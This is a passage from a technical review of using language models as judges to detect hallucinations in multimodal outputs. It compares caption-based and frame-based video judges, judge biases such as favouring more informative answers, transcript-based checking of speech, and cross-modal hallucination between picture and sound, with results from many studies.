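*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real example of this in text. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded the true difference.

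The judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. The formula's denominator was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong result, but the new interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which is too wide to show which model was better. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for every model compared, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when those rates differ between models.

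### Other captioners and more captions

Using a captioner from a different company than the evaluated model is easy, but it probably removes only a small part of the errors they share. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, coming from the same company raised models' agreement on errors by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face, but that agreement was already far above chance. A more accurate captioner still helps because it makes fewer mistakes for another model to share.

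Several captions can help more if their errors are independent. Suppose three captions each have the error rates from the example, and the judge flags a claim only if none of them supports it. The false accusation rate would fall from 33.5% to 3.8%, since a true detail missing from one caption would usually appear in another. The catch rate would also fall, from 93% to 80%, because any of the three captions could repeat a false claim. The measured rate would be 11.4% instead of 39.45%. These figures are a best case, because real captioners tend to leave out the same background details.

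An early system of this kind is *CrossCheckGPT* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2024), which rests on the idea that independent models are unlikely to invent the same thing. In one version, each of several models writes ten descriptions of a video. A judge then checks whether each description supports each sentence of the answer under test. The score for a sentence $s$ is:

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_j w_j\,u_j(s)$$

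Here $u_j(s)$ is the share of model $j$'s descriptions that don't support the sentence, and $w_j$ is that model's weight. A high score suggests a hallucination. In another version, the models look for factual errors in the sentence directly instead of writing descriptions.

The researchers tested both on 175 short videos with sound. They compared the resulting rankings of models with a ranking based on human-written descriptions, using rank correlations:

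| Evidence used to check the answers | Visual descriptions | Audio descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluated model's own repeated descriptions | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Several models looking for errors in each sentence | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Descriptions written by several models | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Having models write descriptions separately worked better than showing them the sentence and asking for errors, which fits the case for blind captioning. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers left their best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, out of the error-finding version. The error-finding version did better on still images.

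The advantage over a model's own repeated descriptions was small for ranking models on visual content (0.89 against 0.87) and larger for scoring individual videos (0.79 against 0.66). These figures measure how well machine-written descriptions can replace human ones, so any gaps in the human descriptions would affect the standard.

The evidence was also less varied than the number of models suggests, because Sun, Manakul and colleagues gave more weight to models whose repeated descriptions agreed with one another. Under their formula, Gemini 1.5 Pro's visual descriptions counted about 33 times as much as those of Video-LLaMA, another model in the test. Consistency is a sensible sign of reliability, but a model can also be consistent because it repeats the same mistake.

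A separate test on written biographies showed why the evidence should come from a variety of models. When only models based on Llama 2 supplied it, Vicuna, also based on Llama 2, appeared to hallucinate less than Mistral. When only Mistral-based models supplied it, Mistral appeared to hallucinate less. With both families, the two scores were almost equal.

### Sending disputed claims back to the video

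The judge can also treat a mismatch with the caption as a reason to check the recording. In the example, the judge would recheck 789 of the 2,000 claims under the strict rule, or 189 under the lenient rule. If every recheck were correct, the false accusations would disappear and the measured rates would be 9.3% and 6.3%. Neither reaches 10%, because the judge never rechecks a hallucination that the caption repeats. Under the lenient rule, the judge also accepts invented details that the caption doesn't mention.

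Feng and colleagues found that a second source helped judges of text credit true answers that the references had missed. On 26 such answers, the average score was between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1 from judges with only the references, and between 0.65 and 0.78 from judges with retrieved facts.

For video, the recheck should probably leave out the caption. The image experiments in *Words or Vision* suggest that a model given both the frames and a false caption may follow the caption again. The recheck should also leave out the claim, for the same reason as in blind captioning. A neutral question such as "What fruit is she slicing?" avoids suggesting either answer.

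### Checking a sample by hand

People can find errors that the captioner and the evaluated model share if they check claims against the recording, not the caption. Their labels also supply the error rates for the correction. In an example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, about 200 labelled answers are enough for a confidence interval less than 10 points wide. But the corrected accuracy there is zero, so the interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero.

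The invented example gives a less favourable picture. Suppose people check 200 claims chosen at random, and the judge has scored a very large number of others. The 95% margins of error, calculated from the standard variance formulas, would be roughly:

| Estimate of the hallucination rate | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points | ±4.2 points |
| Judge's rate, corrected with the formula | ±10.6 points | ±5.4 points |
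| Human labels, adjusted using the judge's verdicts | ±3.9 points | ±3.3 points |

The correction formula does worse here than ignoring the judge and counting the hallucinations that people found. It becomes worthwhile when a team can reuse the error rates for other models without new labels, but Fiedler's results suggest that this reuse is unreliable. The last row uses PPI++, which starts from the human count and adjusts it according to how informative the judge's verdicts are. It was the most dependable method in Fiedler's tests, though it overstated Gemma's lead on the biology questions. All these margins would be wider in practice, because claims about the same video are not independent.

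The sample must include claims that the judge did not flag, because checking only flagged claims would reveal the ones it flagged wrongly but not the hallucinations it missed. Under the lenient rule in the example, 74 of the 1,811 unflagged claims are false, so someone who checked 100 of them would expect to find about four hallucinations.

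## Is a caption as good as letting the judge watch the video?

A judge with the video frames can check claims about details the caption leaves out, such as the dog in the kitchen, and it doesn't inherit the captioner's mistakes. But it can misread the footage or give it too little weight. Few experiments change only what the judge receives, so it is hard to say which kind of judge does better.

### An early comparison

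In 2024, Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT grade answers using captions that GPT-4V had written from ten frames of each video. They also tested whether the captions were a fair substitute for the frames. They took 200 videos from each of three collections, with one question and two answers per video, and had GPT-4V grade the same answers directly from the frames. The service's filters blocked some requests, leaving 490 videos.

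The two judges' scores were moderately correlated (0.47). Excluding ties, the judges preferred the same answer in over 70% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. ChatGPT gave lower scores, averaging 2.9 out of 5 compared with 3.5 for GPT-4V.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare either judge with people here, so we can't tell from the figures which one was right when they disagreed. GPT-4V wrote the captions that ChatGPT read, so some of the agreement may come from shared misreadings. The caption was not the only difference between the judges' inputs, because only ChatGPT had a reference answer, although GPT-4V's prompt told it to compare the prediction with one. The researchers also chose pairs in which ChatGPT already preferred one answer, so agreement on closer pairs could be lower.

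They then trained their model on about 17,000 pairs of answers that ChatGPT had scored from captions, and its average accuracy on three existing question sets rose from 62.65% to 70.75%. The scores were evidently good enough to learn from, though training can also pass the captions' content to the model.

### Text-only judges against video judges

In *VideoJudge*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in which judges rated answers from 1 to 5. The text-only judges, from the Qwen3 family, read a detailed description of each video written by the much larger model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The video judges, which included Qwen2.5-VL-72B and smaller models from the same family, received up to 180 frames.

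The table gives results for eight of the judges on four benchmarks. For the two sets of rated answers, the figure is the rank correlation between the judge's ratings and the target ratings. For VATEX, it is the typical distance between the judge's ratings and human ratings, so lower is better. For LongVideoBench, it is how often the judge rated a correct answer above a wrong one. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

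| Judge | Input | LLaVA-Video answers | VideoChatGPT answers | VATEX (error) | LongVideoBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Description | 0.78 | 0.61 | 2.18 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | Description | 0.72 | 0.58 | 2.42 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | Description | 0.73 | 0.61 | 2.06 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-14B | Description | 0.69 | 0.58 | 2.38 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Frames | 0.63 | 0.51 | 2.27 | 0.56 |
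| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Frames | 0.77 | 0.65 | 2.36 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Frames | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Frames | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.40 | 0.71 |

The two large video judges beat every text-only judge on all four benchmarks, and Waheed and colleagues conclude in their abstract that video input is "crucial" for this kind of evaluation. But the largest text-only judge had only 14 billion parameters, so the video judges' advantage may come from seeing the frames, from their larger size, or both.

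Text-only judges did about as well as video judges of similar size. Qwen3-4B beat Qwen2.5-VL-3B on three of the four benchmarks, while Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each did better on two. Even Qwen3-1.7B matched the 7B video judge on the LLaVA-Video answers and beat it on LongVideoBench.

The small text-only judges relied on descriptions written by a 72-billion-parameter model that had watched the video. Waheed and colleagues point out that the total compute should include writing those descriptions.

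Among the text-only judges, Qwen3-14B did worse than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on every benchmark, and letting the smaller models reason at length usually lowered their correlations. Perhaps the descriptions lacked details that the judges needed and that more reasoning could not supply.

The first two benchmarks need some caution because their target ratings came from models. A generator wrote answers meant to deserve ratings from 1 to 4, and an evaluator kept only those it rated as intended. Two people checked 250 pairs with targets of 2 and 3, and each agreed with the intended order more than 92% of the time. The order is therefore probably right, but mistakes a model inserts on purpose may be easier to spot than ones it makes by accident.

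All the judges' ratings on VATEX were far from the human ratings. Qwen3-0.6B, working from descriptions, had an error of 1.44, almost the same as the 32B video judge's. This benchmark may therefore measure how generously a judge rates more than how much information it has about the video.

Oguz, Hamidullah and colleagues (2026), in *DualFact+*, compared checking facts against captions with checking them against the video, using videos of cooking and furniture-making. Of the facts about how someone carried out an action, such as what went into which bowl, 21.55% counted as correct when checked against a caption and 60.34% when checked against the video. They conclude that caption-only checking overestimates hallucinations, which is consistent with the problem ARGUS had when its human captions left out true details.

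Yet the caption-based scores agreed better with human judgements. For facts that name the action, ingredient, tool or place, the correlation was 0.534 with the caption and 0.423 with the video. One possible reason is that a judge checking the video can accept false claims too easily. Oguz and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "cut the lemon" when a cook cuts a cucumber near a lemon. A judge that looks for a lemon in the frames will find one and may accept the claim, whereas a caption that names the cucumber shows the mistake.

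### Recordings too long to watch

A video judge can see most of a short clip, but it has to work from a selection of frames when the recording is long, so it can miss things much as a caption does.

*PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) tested 17 judges on seven collections of related videos, each about 100 hours long. Every question required evidence from two separate segments. A model wrote a correct answer and four worse ones with errors in visual details, such as colours, gestures, positions or on-screen graphics. The judge then chose the better of two answers, using 128 frames and either a transcript or the sound from the same parts of the videos.

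The benchmark has 630 such pairs. The best judge, Gemini-3.7-Flash, made the intended choice in 75.4% of them. On a sample of 152 pairs, 93.0% of human ratings agreed with the intended choice. But the raters had an easier task, because a model had already found the key moments and the page highlighted the differences between the answers.

The judges depended on a search system that ranked both of the right segments in its top ten for only 37.9% of questions. Islam and Song examined 100 pairs that the strongest judges got wrong and sorted them by cause:

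| Cause of the wrong choice | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The search did not find the deciding evidence | 61% |
| The search found the right half-minute, but the sampled frames missed the moment | 15% |
| The judge had the evidence but reasoned badly | 16% |
| The judge misread a visible detail | 6% |
| The intended answer was probably wrong | 2% |

In about three-quarters of these cases, the judge never received the deciding evidence. Better search would not fix everything, because Qwen-3.7-Flash improved only from 67.5% to 73.6% when it was given frames from just the two relevant segments, which is still far below the human figure.

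Removing either the frames or the transcript lowered the judges' scores by 2 to 7 points. This drop is surprisingly small, because the wrong answers were supposed to look as good as the right one to anyone who had only the transcript. A judge that couldn't tell them apart without the frames would score 50%, so the best judges should have lost far more.

The filter meant to guarantee this was weak. Two models ranked the correct answer and the four wrong ones from text alone, and Islam and Song rejected a set only if both models recovered the complete order. A single mistake by either model was enough for the set to pass, even if that model placed most of the answers correctly.

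Another result suggests that the judge could get some answers right from the wording alone. When the researchers spaced the 128 frames evenly over the whole collection, the judge received about one frame for every 47 minutes of video. Few of those frames can have shown the deciding moments, but Gemini-3.7-Flash still chose correctly 71.0% of the time. The loss of 2 to 7 points therefore probably understates how much a judge needs the frames to check a visual detail.

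*PlaylistEval* also doesn't test captions in the sense used here, because a transcript records only what people said and a caption could mention the colour or gesture that decides a pair. The result does show that speech alone is a poor substitute for speech and video together.

The 3B and 7B judges that Waheed and colleagues trained on short clips scored 48.3% and 47.8%, no better than guessing, although the 7B model had matched or beaten much larger judges on some of the group's own benchmarks. A team evaluating hour-long recordings can't rely on a judge's results on short clips.

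Cost is a weaker argument for captions than it was in 2024. Gemini-3.7-Flash judged all 630 pairs, with frames and sound, for $21.44, or about 3.4 cents each. Captions still save money when there are many thousands of answers to judge, but for a modest test the price of frames need not determine which method to use.

### Judges that have the image but don't use it well

Giving a judge the deciding evidence may not affect its verdict. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested this on still images in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* by removing the image from the judge's input. GPT-4o agreed with human preferences on 66.5% of pairs with the image and 65.5% without it. Across six judges and two benchmarks, including the image never raised accuracy by much more than four points, and in two cases accuracy was slightly higher without it.

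Zou and colleagues trace the problem to informativeness bias, a preference for the answer with more explanation, facts or detail, even when the extra material is false. In one example, a judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. One correctly said that the image didn't show the name, but the judge chose the other, which invented a name and claimed it was inscribed on a bench. When asked the question directly, the same model correctly replied that the name could not be determined.

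To measure the bias, they had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without the image. They then compared the judges' accuracy on pairs where people preferred that answer and pairs where people preferred the other one. GPT-4o as a judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time on the first group but only 26.3% on the second, much worse than guessing. The 59-point gap shrank to about 45 when the two answers were of similar length, so a preference for longer answers explains only part of it.

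This is a serious problem for detecting hallucinations, because an invented detail makes an answer more informative. A judge choosing between "she slices a lemon" and "she slices a lemon while a dog lies at her feet" might prefer the second even if the video shows no dog. The bias may be weaker in a claim-by-claim check, since the judge in these experiments was prompted to consider depth and level of detail as well as accuracy.

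*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) separates two ways a judge can let a false visual claim pass. The judge may misread the image, or it may read the image correctly and still fail to mark the claim down. An accurate caption could correct a misreading, but it may not help a judge that already has the right information and ignores it.

#### Are these judges really blind?

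A judge may be using the image even if removing it lowers accuracy only slightly. If the better answer in most pairs is also the better written, the judge can choose correctly from the text alone. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) measured judges' ability to tell right from wrong answers separately from their general tendency to accept or reject. Replacing the image with a blank one lowered that ability in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and test condition.

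Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, examined a more direct test, which edits the image so that a false statement becomes true. Suppose the text says "lime" and the picture shows a lemon. If someone edits the lemon into a lime, a judge that uses the picture should change its verdict. The score subtracts changes that have nothing to do with the content:

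$$\text{grounding score}=\text{share of verdicts that change after the edit}-\text{share that change after a harmless re-encoding}$$

A judge that ignores the image scores 0, but a judge that looks at the image and misses the edit could also score 0. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore recommend also measuring how often, given the original image, the judge rates an accurate text above the same text with a visual error. A judge that can't see the image should prefer the accurate text no more than half the time.

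Nine judges were tested on four sets of image questions, and their results were averaged. GPT-4o had a grounding score of 0.43 and caught the error 65% of the time. The newest judge, Gemini-3.5-Flash, did best, with 0.70 and 87%. On one set of 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision caught every error but had a grounding score of 0, so relying on the edit test alone would have meant wrongly rejecting it.

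The claim that judges are nearly blind is therefore too strong, and it probably fits recent models less well than older ones. The judges' preference for informative answers is harder to dismiss, because Zou and colleagues found it when the judges had the image.

#### Lenient judges of video

In *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) found a cruder failure in some early video judges. They had several models rate answers about videos that averaged 22 seconds. Video-LLaVA gave average scores close to 4 out of 5 in nearly every category, whichever model had written the answers. LLaMA-VID's scores were almost as high.

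For comparison, Liu and Zhang had text-only models debate each answer using a reference answer, without the video. LLaMA-VID's own answers received average scores below 2 in these debates. Video-LLaVA's agreement with the debates was close to zero, on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o, judging from the video, agreed with them much more, reaching 0.60 in its best category.

Liu and Zhang assumed that the debates were the most reliable standard and did not compare them with people's judgments. The reference answers may also have led the debaters to reject true details, as incomplete references did in other experiments. But even if the debates were unreliable, a judge that gives almost every answer a 4 can't help find hallucinations. Further training of Video-LLaVA improved its agreement only slightly.

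The small vision model in Kumar's cartoon experiment also tended to agree when given a frame and a claim to confirm. These are all weak or old models, and capable judges have other faults. *VideoRewardBench* (2025) tested 28 reward models on video and reports significant limitations. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) criticises that benchmark for using short answers and a scoring method whose results depend on the order in which the judge reads them.

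The order of the answers affects some judges. Islam and Song swapped the two answers in every pair, so a judge that ignores order should switch positions. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite chose the same position both times in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 14.8% for Qwen-3.8-Max. Anyone using a video judge to compare answers should run it in both orders.

### Which claims suit a caption, and which need frames?

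A caption works best for checking claims about things that almost any competent captioner would mention, such as the main activity, the people involved and the general course of events. It also helps when a recording is too long for the judge, provided the captioner went through all of it. A captioner that sees only a few frames will miss the same brief moments as a judge that sees only a few.

Frames are more important for small visual details and for objects that the caption doesn't mention. In the kitchen clip, the claims would divide roughly like this:

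| Claim | With a caption | With frames |
|---|---|---|
| A woman slices fruit | Almost any caption should settle it | A few frames should settle it |
| The fruit is a lemon | Depends on whether the captioner named it correctly | Needs a clear view and a judge that reads it correctly |
| A dog lies at her feet | Usually left open, because captions rarely list what is absent | Can be ruled out if the frames show the floor |
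| She turns her head after picking up the knife | Settled if the caption gives both events in order | Needs several frames close together |
| A kettle whistles off-screen | Settled only if the captioner had the sound and mentioned it | Silent frames can't settle it |

The number of frames matters most for brief events and for their order. Waheed and colleagues found that their trained judge improved as they raised the limit to about 120 frames per video, but barely improved beyond that. This result is an average over many questions, so 120 frames may still miss a turn of the head. A long recording would need many more frames, or a good way to find the right moment.

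Frames also can't always prove that something didn't happen. If a dog walks through the kitchen between two sampled frames, a judge could wrongly call a mention of the dog a hallucination. A judge should be more willing to reject a claim about a lasting feature of the scene, such as the colour of an apron, than one about a momentary event.

### Giving the judge both

A judge given both a caption and the frames could use each to fill gaps in the other. None of the video studies above had one judge check the same claims with only a caption, with only frames, and with both, and then compared all three sets of verdicts with human labels. The closest experiments used still images.

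Zhou and colleagues found that adding a caption modestly improved the performance of graders that already had the image. Zou and colleagues found no consistent benefit when a judge wrote its own caption before judging. Across eight judges and two benchmarks, accuracy rose in eight of the 16 cases and fell in the other eight, always by less than two points.

The results are compatible, because people may have corrected the captions that Zhou and colleagues used. A judge's own caption contains only what the judge already perceived, correctly or not. These captions also often left out details that the candidate answers mentioned, and Zou and colleagues found that the judge then accepted unsupported details it could not check against the caption.

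Their remedy, BIRCH, has the judge start from the answers instead. The judge corrects each answer against the image, removes unsupported claims, and merges the two corrected versions into a reference. It then compares the original answers with that reference. BIRCH raised accuracy by about 3 to 10 points for every judge. In a test with one of the models, it roughly doubled the time per judgement.

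Unlike in blind captioning, the judge in BIRCH sees the claims before it writes the reference. This helps the reference cover the details in dispute, but the judge may simply confirm what it reads. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that false claims sometimes survive the correction. The gains were largest for models with strong vision, so a weak judge is probably safer with a blind caption.

The judge in *MJ1* (2026) also has both answers in its prompt from the start, but it describes the images before it analyses the answers. It then splits the answers into claims and checks them against its description. Recording the visual evidence early helps because a model's attention to an image fades as it writes a long analysis. *MJ1* credits this sequence for the judge's strong results. Zou and colleagues' version added a caption but had no separate step for checking each claim.

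Some video evaluations give the judge both human-written text and the recording. *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology* (2026) tests whether models understand the implied meaning of videos. It has Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the models' explanations with human annotations, and it requires the judge to receive the same video and soundtrack as the models it grades. This seems sensible when the annotation explains the point of a video but doesn't list everything in it.

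Extra text can also make a good video judge worse. Liu and Zhang gave GPT-4o the video along with reviews by other judges, some unreliable, and it agreed less with the study's standard than when it judged alone. Keeping only the reviewers that had done best in each category did not solve the problem. A faulty caption might have a similar effect, particularly since models often follow text that contradicts an image. A team that adds captions to a video judge should therefore check on a labelled sample that they improve its judgments.

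## How are claims about sound and speech checked?

A caption written from silent frames can't help a judge decide whether a kettle whistled. It also leaves out speech, tone of voice, music, and the timing of sounds. Suppose the woman in the kitchen clip also says "Lovely weather" sarcastically while a waltz plays on the radio. The evaluated model could get any of this wrong, and the judge would need evidence from the soundtrack to notice.

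### What can stand in for the sound?

A text-only judge can receive a written account of the soundtrack in three main forms:

| Evidence | Example for the kitchen clip | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | "Lovely weather." | The sarcasm, the waltz and the kettle |
| List of sound events | Music 0:00–0:10, speech 0:02–0:03, whistle 0:06–0:09 | The words, the tone and the kind of music |
| Audio caption | "A woman speaks sarcastically over a waltz, then a kettle whistles." | The exact words and times, and any sound the captioner didn't mention |

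A judge can use all three together, but it would still need the picture, or a description of it, to check a claim that the kettle is off-screen.

*AIR-Bench*, an early benchmark by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), has more than 2,000 open-ended questions about speech, natural sounds and music. The recordings came from existing datasets with written labels such as the transcript, the speaker's age and emotion, the instruments, or a caption of the sounds. GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers from these labels, and people then reviewed them. GPT-4 also scored each answer from the evaluated models twice, with the order of the reference and the model's answer swapped the second time.

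Yang and colleagues used the datasets' own labels because a model extracting labels from the audio might make mistakes. They also mixed pairs of clips and recorded which was louder and which came first, so GPT-4 had evidence about volume and timing that an ordinary caption might omit. They report that GPT-4's scores were highly consistent with human evaluation. But the reference answers could repeat any label errors that the reviewers missed.

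*MISHAP-Bench* (2026) gives its judge an audio description and a rubric for each question. The rubric states what counts as an unsupported answer and what counts as a valid one. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with human labels to find rubrics that were too strict or too lenient. Correcting these rubrics could make up for some gaps in the description, but the judge's agreement with the same labels would then overstate how well it does on new answers.

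### Scoring descriptions of sound, music and speech

*AudioCapBench* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models from OpenAI and Google to describe 1,000 recordings: 400 of environmental sound, 300 of music and 300 of speech. The reference captions came from existing datasets and included professional musicians' descriptions of the music. The judge, GPT-4.1, read these captions and the model's description but did not hear the recording.

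It gave each description three scores from 0 to 10. Accuracy measures whether the description is correct, and completeness measures how much of the references it covers. For hallucination, 10 means that the model invented nothing. The overall score is the average of the three. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Accuracy | Completeness | Hallucination (higher is better) | Overall |
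|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.18 | 6.39 | 5.42 | 6.00 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 5.52 | 5.12 | 6.30 | 5.65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.01 | 4.43 | 6.47 | 5.30 |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 1.63 | 1.41 | 7.90 | 3.65 |

The model with the best hallucination score came last overall. Qiu and colleagues explain that it wrote brief, generic descriptions, which gave it few chances to invent anything. Some video models showed the same pattern in ARGUS.

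Gemini 3 Pro's descriptions were the most complete, but its hallucination score was lower than GPT-4o Audio's. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to detailed descriptions being more likely to contain fabrications. Part of the difference may come from the prompt, which counts any sound that the references don't support as invented. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the references may not cover every valid description.

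They also acknowledge that relying on one judge may introduce bias, and their results include no comparison with human ratings. This weakens their conclusion that older measures based on shared words are inadequate. They take the weak correlation between those measures and GPT-4.1's scores as confirmation. The conclusion is plausible, since "fireworks exploding" and "multiple explosions going off" share hardly any words, but without human ratings, the weak correlation doesn't show which measure is right.

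According to the abstract, all models did best on speech and worst on music, but in the detailed scores, only ten of the 13 did best on speech and 11 did worst on music. Gemini 3 Pro did best on environmental sound. The categories are also hard to compare, because checking a model against a musician's description of genre, tempo and mood is a different test from checking it against a short list of noises.

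### Checking claims against a transcript

A transcript is most useful when the speaker explains the subject aloud, as in many medical and educational videos. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, used transcripts to check Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can answer a question by finding and citing YouTube videos. They collected 11,943 pairs of a claim and its cited video, of which 7,084 were on medical topics, 779 on economics and 4,080 on general knowledge.

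The auditors transcribed each video with Whisper, a speech recognition model, and added the video's title, description and upload date. Three judges read this text and decided whether it supported the claim. The auditors prepared the text independently, but they don't know what Gemini had access to, so some of the text may not have been hidden from Gemini.

| Judge | Claims found unsupported, by topic | Most common problem | Agreement with annotator 1 | Agreement with annotator 2 |
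|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8–6.0% | Specific detail missing from the text | 90.2% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.7–6.5% | Specific detail missing from the text | 80.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2–18.7% | Overstatement | 82.4% | 94.1% |

The judges differed mainly in how much exaggeration they allowed. In one video about a genetic condition, the speaker says that nail changes become less frequent from the thumb to the other fingers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output said that they become less severe. One judge labeled this an overstatement, another labeled it unverifiable, and Grok accepted it. In 87.7% of cases, all three judges agreed on whether a claim was supported, but most claims were supported, so agreement would be high even if the judges often disagreed about the doubtful ones.

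For the human check, two annotators labelled separate samples of 102 and 101 claims. Gemini 3 Flash had flagged about half of the claims in each sample. The second annotator found no errors among the 50 claims that Gemini 3 Flash had passed, but a sample of 50 can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 6%. Since the model passed around 95% of all claims, misses at that rate would roughly double the share of unsupported claims. The paper doesn't specify whether the annotators watched the videos. If they read only the text, they could not have noticed anything missing from it.

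Judges can't use a transcript to confirm details that appear only on screen. The prompt tells them that they can't see the visuals, and that a claim is unverifiable if it gives a specific number or colour that isn't in the text. If a percentage appears on a chart but nobody reads it aloud, a correct claim about it will look like a hallucination.

To estimate how often this happened, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos as well as the text for 997 pairs, about half of them previously judged unsupported. With the video, it found 62.6% supported, a net gain of about 125 claims, so at least a quarter of the previously unsupported claims became supported. Many of these were probably false accusations, but a judge with the video can also accept claims too easily, and people did not check the changed verdicts.

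The results also suggest that tone is hard to judge from a transcript. The judges had a label for claims that misread sarcasm or emotion, but the published breakdown of errors shows no judge using it. Sarcasm may have been rare in these videos, but a judge that reads "Lovely weather" in a transcript also has little reason to suspect that the speaker meant the opposite.

### When the transcriber corrects the speaker

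A transcript can also replace what someone said with what they probably meant to say. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* while checking AI-generated video advertisements for mispronounced words. In one clothing advertisement, the narrator says "bolt neck" when the script has "boat neck".

One judge checks narration in two steps. A speech-to-text model transcribes each line, and a language model then compares the transcript with the script and decides which differences are mispronunciations. If the narration mispronounces "boat neck" but the speech-to-text model still writes "boat neck", the language model can't detect the error.

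On 54 lines that listeners had labelled as mispronounced, two newer transcribers often returned the script word for word:

| Transcriber | Mispronounced lines transcribed exactly as scripted |
|---|---|
| Azure Speech (the one in use) | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 30% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 46% |

The listeners had seen the judge's output before making these labels, which may have favoured the transcriber already in use. Most lines also had only one listener. Still, the gap is large enough to justify testing a transcriber on known mistakes before using its transcripts as evidence.

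The judge can still be inaccurate even when its transcriber preserves mistakes. In a separate pass, the listeners labelled 208 lines from the audio alone and found 43 with a mispronunciation. The judge caught 28 of them, but 62 of its 90 flags were wrong. When the language model could hear the audio in the second step, the number of catches on the 54 lines fell from 44 to 38. Agarwaal and colleagues suspect that the model mistook mispronunciations for the narrator's accent.

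A corrected transcript is harmless for most questions about what a speaker means, and may help, but it is misleading when the claim is about the exact words. If the narrator says "bolt neck" and the transcript has been corrected to "boat neck", the judge would mark a model's report of "bolt neck" as a hallucination and accept a report of "boat neck".

### Hearing what the picture suggests

Models that receive both video and sound can confuse the two, an error researchers call cross-modal hallucination. A model may report barking because a dog is visible, or report that a bird is visible because one is audible. *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 5,302 yes/no questions about 2,136 videos, nearly half of which have a soundtrack from another video. Each question asks whether a visible object is making a sound, whether the source of a sound is visible, or whether the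 picture and soundtrack match.

The six models tested did poorly. The best scored 61.3% at judging whether a visible object was making a sound, where guessing would give 50%. Two others answered "yes" almost every time. These models are several generations old, so the scores don't describe current ones.

In another experiment, more relevant to judges, Kim, Oh and colleagues had a video-only model caption the picture and an audio-only model caption the sound, then gave both captions to the language-model part of each system in place of the recording. All six systems became more accurate at both kinds of question about objects. For Video-LLaMA, accuracy on the sound questions rose from 50.2% to 62.3%. A captioner that receives only the sound can't be misled by the sight of a dog into reporting a bark. But the two captioning models were also better at these questions than most of the systems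 they assisted, so the gain may come partly from better perception.

Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, argue that the pictures in AVHBench are not misleading enough. They point out that accuracy on the benchmark's sound questions is 75.6% with the video and 73.0% without it, so the picture helps slightly when it should distract. They made a harder test from 250 ordinary clips and 250 clips whose soundtracks they replaced with mismatched ones.

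Qwen2.5-Omni had to describe what it saw and heard, both in ordinary clips and in clips whose sound didn't match the picture. Its account of the sound scored 60% on the ordinary clips and 23% on the mismatched ones. In one mismatched clip, a helicopter flies over a city while a baby cries and a child speaks on the soundtrack. The model described the sound of the helicopter as "clear and distinct".

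The model had picked up information about the sounds, but the picture overrode it. When Selvakumar and colleagues decoded the model's internal representations of the audio, they found evidence of the right sounds at a rate of 61.4%. When they then blocked the flow of information from the picture to the answer in the model's later layers, its descriptions of sound improved by about half.

The fall from 60% to 23% is an extreme case, because mismatched soundtracks are rare in real recordings. But the 60% may overstate how well the model recognizes sounds from the audio. On ordinary clips, blocking the flow of information from the sound lowered the score by only about 10%, which suggests that the model could infer many sounds from the picture. An evaluation that uses only ordinary clips would give it credit for those guesses.

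The judge in this study, Qwen3-32B, compared the descriptions with human captions of the soundtrack. On 200 descriptions, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.816 with ratings by two graduate students. Like the judge, the students read only the text, so the correlation shows that the judge compares descriptions with captions much as people do, but not whether the captions mention every sound.

An audio-visual model is a risky captioner for the same reason. It might add helicopter noise to the caption, and the judge would then accept the same hallucination from the evaluated model. Captioning the soundtrack without the picture should prevent this shared mistake, although an audio-only captioner can still get sounds wrong.

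### Judges that can't hear, and judges that don't listen

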